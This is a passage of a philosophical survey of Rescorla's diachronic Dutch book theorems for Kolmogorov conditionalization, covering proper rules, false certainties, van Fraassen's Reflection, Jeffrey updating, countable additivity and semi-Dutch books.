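Berti and colleagues describe a common practice that may seem to be a counterexample. In the theory of continuous-time processes, mathematicians usually include every event of probability zero in the σ-field that represents information at time 0. If each complete path has probability zero, taking this σ-field literally means that the observer knows the whole path before the process begins. But adding these events changes conditional probabilities only on a set of probability zero, so the practice is a harmless convention as long as nobody treats the σ-field as a list of what the observer knows. The practice is not a counterexample to Rescorla's claim if the claim concerns only σ-fields meant to describe learning.

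### Considering only proper rules

One proposed amendment to Rescorla's framework considers only proper update rules from the start, on the ground that an agent who gains complete knowledge about G should be certain of what it knows. With this restriction, one can characterize rcds without mentioning bets, using Bas van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present opinion to lie within the range of the opinions it may come to hold.

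For a finite example, suppose the agent will learn only whether the coin's bias is at most 1/2. If the principle applies to its credences as a whole, its initial credences must be a weighted average of the two sets of credences it may adopt. Let w be the weight on the set it will adopt if the bias is at most 1/2. Because the rule is proper, that set gives "the bias is at most 1/2" probability 1 and the other set gives it probability 0, so the weighted average is w. The agent's initial credence in this proposition is 1/2, so w is 1/2. The initial probability of "heads, and the bias is at most 1/2" is 1/8. Only the first set contributes to this probability, so the planned credence in heads must be 1/4, as the ratio formula requires. Without properness, the weights would not be fixed and the argument would fail.

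### When the new certainty is false

So far the agent has always learned something true. But a navigator may misjudge the distance to a landmark, or an astronomer may miscalculate a comet's velocity, and then become certain of the wrong figure and update on it. In *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, Rescorla (2022) proves a Dutch book theorem that allows for such mistakes, though only for evidence with positive prior probability. He argues that a norm is needed even if, as a referee suggested, scientists who update on a measurement merely treat it as true for certain purposes, because there are still better and worse ways to adjust one's other credences to an idealizing assumption.

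The 2023 paper combines the two generalizations, allowing evidence that had probability zero and may also be false. The agent acquires a certainty profile instead of knowledge about G. The profile assigns credence 1 or 0 to every event in G. Each profile matches some outcome ω, giving credence 1 to the events that contain ω and 0 to the rest, but ω need not be the true outcome. For example, the agent may become certain that the coin's bias is 0.4 when it is actually 0.8. The bookie acquires the same certainties as the agent, since a bookie who knew the truth could profit just by being better informed.

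In this setting, an agent can use a rule only if the rule is proper. If a rule is improper at ω, an agent who acquires the matching profile must have credence 1 in some event, but the rule requires a lower credence in it, so the agent cannot follow the rule. This point does not depend on Evidential Certainty, a norm Rescorla is skeptical of. The 2018 theorems could cover improper rules because they concern knowledge, and someone can know a thing without being certain of it.

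A usable rule must now also be proper everywhere, not just with probability 1. Rescorla imagines an agent who suspects that an evil demon will make it certain of something false, and that this false certainty will match one of the outcomes where the rule is improper. The agent may think this quite likely even though it gives those outcomes probability zero. The theorem of Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski shows that a rule that is proper everywhere may not exist, even when G is countably generated.

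Giving up the integral formula would not help. D. Ramachandran proved that if some rcd is proper with probability 1 and some update rule is proper everywhere, then some rcd is proper everywhere. When G is countably generated, one can construct it by taking the first rcd and substituting the proper rule's credences at the outcomes where it is improper. Those outcomes have probability 0, so the integral formula still holds. In the usual statistical model, where an outcome pairs a state of the world with the data, an everywhere proper rcd exists as long as the space of pairs is Borel.

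The original Dutch book no longer guarantees the bookie a profit. Take the coin agent from the previous section, who plans to have credence x/2 in heads when the bias x is at most 1/2. Suppose it becomes certain that the bias is 0.4 when the bias is actually 0.8. At time 2 it sells the bookie a ticket on heads for 20 cents. The conditional bet from time 1 is called off because the true bias is above 1/2, so the bookie has no bet to offset the ticket. If the coin lands tails, the agent keeps the 20 cents and pays 6.25 cents on the side bet, for a net gain of 13.75 cents.

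Rescorla repairs the book by making the second bet depend on the true bias in the same way as the first. The bookie now makes the same offer whatever the two of them have become certain of. If the true bias x is greater than 0 and at most 1/2, the agent sells a ticket on heads for x/2 dollars. Otherwise the bet is off. An agent who is certain that the bias is 0.4 is also certain that the bet is on at a price of 20 cents. That price matches its credence in heads, so it considers the bet fair. An agent who is certain that the bias is 0.8 is certain that the bet is off, so it has no objection either. The proof uses properness at this step.

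The table gives the agent's total gain in dollars from each book.

| True bias | Agent is certain of | Toss | Original book | Repaired book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | either | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | heads | −0.8625 | −0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | tails | +0.1375 | −0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | heads | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | tails | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The repaired book also makes the agent's mistake clearer. The second offer is always the same, so the bookie could make it at time 1, when the agent would refuse the bet that it is sure to accept at time 2.

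In general, a non-factive Dutch book must lose the agent money at every pair (ω, v), where ω matches the agent's certainties and v is the true outcome. Rescorla proves that such a book exists against a proper update rule if and only if the rule is not an rcd. Joint measurability is much easier to defend here than in the dispute with Meehan and Zhang, because ω and v can differ, so the diagonal (ω = v) no longer covers every possibility.

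The converse theorem follows in a few lines from the factive one. A book that makes the agent lose at every pair also makes the agent lose on the diagonal, where the agent's certainties are true. The factive theorem shows that no book can do this to an agent who updates with a regular conditional distribution (rcd).

For the same reason, the converse protects the agent less than its factive counterpart does. It excludes only books on which the bookie wins at every pair, not those on which the bookie can win and cannot lose. Suppose an agent with the correct coin rule becomes certain that the bias is 0.4, and the bookie offers a bet on which the agent pays $1 if the bias is anything else. The agent considers the bet fair, though it can lose money and cannot gain any. If it thought beforehand that it had a 10 percent chance of becoming certain of a false value, it would have valued a plan to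 accept such bets at −10 cents. Every proper rule has this weakness, because it makes the agent certain of things that may be false. The weakness therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer another proper rule to an rcd.

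## Do the theorems oblige a rational agent to update this way?

A Dutch book theorem shows which agents a bookie can exploit. A Dutch book argument adds premises about rationality to conclude that people ought not to be exploitable in this way. Rescorla offers the theorems but does not use them to argue that Kolmogorov conditionalization is the rational response to evidence. He thinks they show that it has uniquely desirable practical properties.

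### Practical and epistemic defects

Turning the theorems into an argument is hard because a liability to lose money is a practical defect, while credences should be based on evidence. For example, the coin agent with the x/2 rule loses nothing if it never meets a bookie. It would even gain money at every outcome if a confused bookie reversed every bet in the book, since it would still consider each bet fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alan Hájek with both this objection and an answer to it. If agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones, as Rescorla's agent does, then an agent who updates with an rcd will also accept sure gains, such as a gift of five cents. The other agents therefore differ only in being exposed to sure losses.

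Defenders of these arguments usually treat the loss as a symptom of an underlying fault. Rescorla's main worry is that the agent's own credences show its plan to be pointlessly risky, as when the coin agent values its future ticket sale at −1/16, rather than that someone else could exploit it. Lewis described such an agent as holding "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". That sounds like inconsistency, which would be an epistemic fault, but the two opinions belong to different times. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has conflicting valuations now, whereas the coin agent has one valuation now and a plan to adopt another later. According to the encyclopedia, this is less like inconsistency than a breach of the probability axioms is, though still plausibly a defect.

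In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang question whether Lewis's two opinions always concern the same transaction. Suppose a fair die has landed. Most people would give credence 1/3 to the sentence "if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2", and would become certain of it on learning that the die landed even. Conditionalization allows their credence to rise to at most 2/3. McNamara and Zhang defend the jump to certainty by denying that, when B contains an "if", a plan to bet on B if A is true must pay the same as a bet on B conditional on A. They prove Dutch book results for a more general rule, which on most theories of conditionals agrees with conditionalization for sentences without an "if". Rescorla's theorems still hold, since his bets depend only on which outcome occurs, but they may not cover an agent's credences in conditionals.

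### The same argument for Reflection

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book like Lewis's to defend a principle that most philosophers reject. His Principle of Reflection says that an agent's credence in H, on the supposition that its later credence in H will be r, should be r. David Christensen's counterexample is a drug that makes people believe they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should not treat their future confidence as evidence that they can fly.

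Suppose the drug has an even chance of working and, if it works, would raise the agent's credence that it can fly to 0.9. Suppose also that the agent's credence is now 0.1, both on the supposition that the drug will work and on the supposition that it won't. Today the agent agrees to sell the bookie, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the agent can fly. The sale goes through only if the drug works. The agent also accepts an even-money side bet that pays it 40 cents if the drug works and costs it 40 cents otherwise. If the drug works, the agent will be willing to buy an identical ticket tomorrow for 90 cents. It therefore loses 40 cents whether or not the drug works.

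If this agent is rational, a sure loss over time does not prove irrationality, and the theorems about updating lose much of their force as norms. Christensen accepted that consequence. Simon Huttegger instead defends Reflection as an ideal of consistency from which an agent in bad circumstances may reasonably depart. Others look for a difference between the Dutch books for Reflection and conditionalization. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. According to the encyclopedia, Briggs's test is whether the bets lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different credences. The bets against a non-conditionalizer lose in all these worlds, but those against the flying agent do not. Anna Mahtani objected that the test counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015)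 proposes that bets show incoherence only if they lose under every interpretation of the sentences involved. The book for Reflection fails this test, but Mahtani leaves open whether the one for conditionalization passes.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2023) rejects Mahtani's test because people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. He replies instead that van Fraassen's bookie has to know the agent's new credence. If the drug works and the bookie doesn't notice, the bookie won't sell the second ticket. The agent, who cannot in fact fly, then gains 50 cents, 10 from the first ticket and 40 from the side bet, so the book does not guarantee a loss.

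Rescorla also uses his non-factive theorems, which allow an agent to become certain of something false. Suppose the agent becomes certain that its new credence is 0.9 and conditionalizes on that. Its credence that it can fly will then be 0.1, so it will be wrong about its own credence, but it will refuse to pay 90 cents for the ticket. The converse theorem shows that no other book can guarantee it a loss. Agents who plan not to conditionalize remain open to a sure loss even in this setting, so the two principles differ in whether violating them exposes an agent to a sure loss. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

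Rescorla's reply depends on people being fallible about their own minds, which fits awkwardly with the superhuman agent of the Kolmogorov theorems. If neither the agent nor the bookie could be mistaken about the agent's credences, van Fraassen's Dutch book would work again. Rescorla says his analysis covers many weakened versions of Reflection, but not all.

A better response for the idealized case is that the Dutch book shows only that today's credences and tomorrow's don't fit together, not which are at fault. In the drug case, tomorrow's are. Skyrms takes a similar view of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the sailing is safe. The theorems don't imply that he should become more trusting now so that the later change will count as conditionalizing. Richard Pettigrew likewise blames the loss on a failure to conditionalize, not on the violation of Reflection. On this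 view, the coin agent can be criticized because it chose its update rule, but the drugged agent can't, because it only foresees what will happen to it.

### Having a plan and accepting the bets

This makes the plan essential to the argument, but the theorems do not show that an agent needs one. As Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, an agent who waits for the evidence and then picks new credences on a whim is safe, because the bookie cannot tell in advance whether to buy or sell. A firm prediction can sometimes replace a plan, since if the agent gives a definite probability to updating in a particular wrong way, the bookie may be able to add a side bet that wins if the agent does something else. But an agent with neither a plan nor a prediction is still safe, and Skyrms agrees that Lewis's proof gives it no reason to adopt an update rule.

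Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected to another assumption, that the agent accepts every acceptable bet. An agent who knows its own plan can foresee the loss and refuse to bet at time 1. In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher also calls van Fraassen's argument for Reflection fallacious.

Skyrms replies that if the coin agent declines the first bets, the bookie can still offer at time 2 to buy a ticket on heads for x/2 whenever the bias x is at most 1/2. The agent will think the price fair and sell. Judged from time 1, the sale alone is worth −6.25 cents, the same as the whole Dutch book, so refusing the first bets gains the agent nothing on average.

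Once the bookie adds Rescorla's small premiums, refusing the first two bets is worse than accepting all three. The premium on each bet has an expected value of 1/128 of a dollar. An agent who accepts all three bets expects to lose 5/128, or about 3.9 cents, while an agent who accepts only the last expects to lose 7/128, or about 5.5 cents. So the coin agent should prefer to accept all three, even though it sees the sure loss coming. The bookie's later offer is also credible, because a bookie who started with the agent's credences and updated correctly would value the ticket at x and be happy to buy it for x/2.

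The agent could escape by resolving to refuse the later sale. But it would then have to ignore its new credences when betting, which would amount to admitting that they are a poor guide to action. Skyrms's reply answers the objection if credences are supposed to guide choices. It does not show that rationality requires coherence whatever the consequences, and Skyrms explicitly denies that it does.

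### What the agent can learn

The theorems also assume the agent gains complete knowledge about a sub-σ-field G, so they do not cover the uncertain learning for which Jeffrey devised his rule. Suppose a blurred label raises the agent's credence that a coin's bias is above 1/2 to 0.8, without making the agent certain of anything. The agent's credence in heads was 3/4 given a bias above 1/2, and 1/4 otherwise. Jeffrey's rule keeps those conditional credences and weights them by the new credences about the bias, giving 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65. Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against agents whose update rule conflicts with Jeffrey's, and Skyrms proved a converse. Rescorla also sets aside memory loss and the discovery of new concepts.

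The theorems also leave out the kind of learning in Gallow's result, where the pieces of evidence the agent might receive overlap. Suppose a hidden object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The agent will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, and nothing more. Its credence in a green sphere is now 1/3, but conditionalizing on either piece of evidence will raise it to 1/2. So the agent will sell a ticket that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere for $2 today and buy it back for $3 tomorrow, losing $1 whatever it learns. The bookie needs no extra information, since the evidence that changes the agent's credence can also prompt the bookie's second offer.

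One could respond that the agent should also notice whether it looked at the object or felt it. It would then learn "I was shown the color, and it was green", which rules out the alternative. If a fair coin determines which fact the agent learns about a green sphere, conditionalizing on this fuller evidence leaves its credence at 1/3, and the Dutch book fails. Lewis seems to have thought that an ideal agent always learns in this way. Gallow argues that some evidence does overlap, for example when perception is inexact.

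Gallow concludes that defenders of the Dutch book argument must hold that the right response to evidence depends on what else the agent might have learned, not only on the agent's prior credences and the evidence itself. This should trouble a Kolmogorov conditionalizer less than most Bayesians, because Kolmogorov conditionalization already makes the response to probability-zero evidence depend on the alternatives, as with the great circle on the globe. But it confirms that the theorems support a norm for one kind of learning, not a general rule for responding to evidence.

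### Infinitely many bets

Without Rescorla's restriction to finitely many bets at a time, even an agent with impeccable credences is open to a sure loss. Vann McGee's 1999 example uses repeated tosses of a fair coin. On the first bet, the agent loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if tails. On the second, the agent loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if the first tail comes on toss two. On the third, the agent loses £12 if the first tail comes on toss two and wins £32 if it comes on toss three. The series continues in the same way, and each bet has an expected gain of £1.

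Yet the agent who accepts them all loses £1 however the coin lands. If the first toss is tails, the agent wins £3 and loses £4. If the first tail comes later, the agent loses £1 on the first bet, then wins a large sum on one bet and loses the same sum on the next. If tails never comes, the agent loses only the £1 on the first bet.

McGee concluded that rational agents must have bounded utilities, meaning there is a limit to how much they can value any outcome. Rescorla follows Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in drawing the milder conclusion that the agent can sensibly refuse the package, because the expected value of an infinite sum can differ from the sum of the expected values.

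Rescorla's theorems assume countable additivity, and this reply also counts against the best-known Dutch book for that axiom, which uses infinitely many bets too. Imagine a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with every number equally likely. Countable additivity forbids this, because if each number has probability zero the total is zero, and if each has the same positive probability the total is infinite. De Finetti thought such a distribution permissible and rejected the axiom. An agent who adopts it gives each number credence zero, and so will give away, for every number, a ticket that pays $1 if that number is drawn. One of the tickets must win, so the agent is sure to lose $1.

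If McGee's book reveals no fault, we need a reason to think the lottery book does. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, tries to separate the two by requiring that the expected gain from the first n bets approach the expected gain from the whole package as n grows. McGee's book fails this test because the first n bets have an expected gain of £n, while the package loses £1. But the lottery book fails it too, because the agent expects to lose nothing by giving away the first n tickets, for every n, while giving away all of them costs $1.

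A condition that Lopez-Wild takes from the statistician David Freedman works better. It requires the agent's running total to stay within some fixed limit at every outcome, however many bets one counts. This allows the book against the lottery agent, whose running total is always 0 or −$1, but excludes McGee's book, where the totals grow without bound. Under this condition, an agent whose credences satisfy the other probability axioms is open to a Dutch book exactly when those credences violate countable additivity. Easwaran (2014) describes a similar restriction from Jon Williamson, which requires the total money paid for the tickets to be finite.

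Such restrictions are realistic, since no casino has unlimited funds, but they don't remove the difficulty. The lottery agent can reply, as Rescorla does to McGee, that it finds each giveaway acceptable but would refuse the whole package. To call the agent irrational, one needs a reason why valuing the parts commits it to valuing an infinite package accordingly when the stakes are bounded, and Rescorla doesn't offer one. There may be better reasons for the axiom than Dutch books. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, notes that Dubins derived a strongly paradoxical consequence from rejecting it, though a much weaker rule is enough to block the paradox.

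### When no rcd exists

Countable additivity matters most on the unusual spaces where no regular conditional distribution exists and every update rule is therefore open to a Dutch book. Suppose a machine picks a point x uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent will learn x exactly. The axiom of choice yields a set M such that neither M nor its complement contains a Borel set of positive length. The agent can coherently treat membership in M like the toss of a fair coin, independent of where x lies, so that for each Borel set B, its credence that x is in both M and B is half the length of B.

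The integral formula then requires, with probability 1, that after learning x the agent have credence 1/2 in M and be certain that the point lies in every interval with rational endpoints that contains x. There are countably many such intervals, and x is the only point they all share, so by countable additivity the agent must be certain of x itself. Its credence in M must then be 1 if x belongs to M and 0 if it does not. The agent therefore cannot meet both requirements without violating countable additivity.

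Rescorla advises agents not to start with such credences, and doubts that anyone could have them. He also compares these cases with Giuseppe Vitali's proof that no countably additive, shift-invariant measure can assign a length to every set of points. He argues that if unconditional probabilities sometimes fail to exist, nobody should be disturbed that conditional ones do too. The comparison isn't exact, because in Vitali's case there are no initial credences, whereas here the agent's initial credences obey every axiom and no bookie can exploit them at time 1. Rescorla's advice therefore adds a requirement on initial credences beyond the probability axioms. A simpler solution for someone who shares de Finetti's doubts is to let the new credences be only finitely additive.

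### What coherence leaves open

Where rcds exist, there are usually many. Suppose an agent follows the correct coin rule at every bias except 0.3, where it plans to have credence 0.9 in heads. The mistake has probability zero, so this rule is still an rcd, and the bookie can arrange at most a semi-Dutch book, a set of acceptable bets that may lose money and cannot gain any. At time 1, the agent agrees to sell a ticket on heads for 30 cents if the bias turns out to be 0.3. If it does, the agent buys the ticket back at time 2 for 90 cents. The agent loses 60 cents if the bias is 0.3 and nothing otherwise.

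Abner Shimony used semi-Dutch books to argue for regularity, the requirement to give every possibility positive credence. Rescorla agrees with Hájek that a semi-Dutch book does not show that an agent is irrational. An agent who is fully confident that a loss won't happen may worry about it, but need not. The sensible coin rule is also open to a semi-Dutch book. The bookie can sell the agent a ticket for 90 cents if the bias is 0.3, then buy it back at the agent's new price of 30 cents. The agent has no objection at time 1 because it gives a bias of 0.3 probability zero. So semi-Dutch books cannot explain why 0.3 is a better credence than 0.9.

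The same freedom exists at every other bias. For any single bias and any credence in heads from 0 to 1, some rcd assigns that credence at that bias. But if the agent departed from the correct rule throughout an interval of biases, however short, the bookie could make a Dutch book against the agent. The theorems therefore constrain the plan as a whole, but they don't rule out any single response to evidence that had probability zero, such as learning that the bias is 0.3.

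Rescorla accepts this result. He says that if avoiding Dutch books were the only constraint on updating, Kolmogorov conditionalization would be as definite a norm as anyone could expect. He doubts that other practical considerations could narrow the choice of rcd, since rational decisions compare expected values, and all rcds for the same P and G give the same expected values at time 1. He leaves open whether epistemic considerations could narrow it.

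In the coin example, at least, a familiar epistemic norm, Lewis's Principal Principle, does rule out 0.9. Under this principle, an agent's credence in an event, given that its chance is r, should be r. Pettigrew has constructed a Dutch book for this principle too, but, as explained in the encyclopedia, it guarantees only an expected loss, calculated from the chances. An agent who is certain that the bias is 0.3 and still pays 90 cents for a $1 ticket on heads has a 30 percent chance of making a profit.
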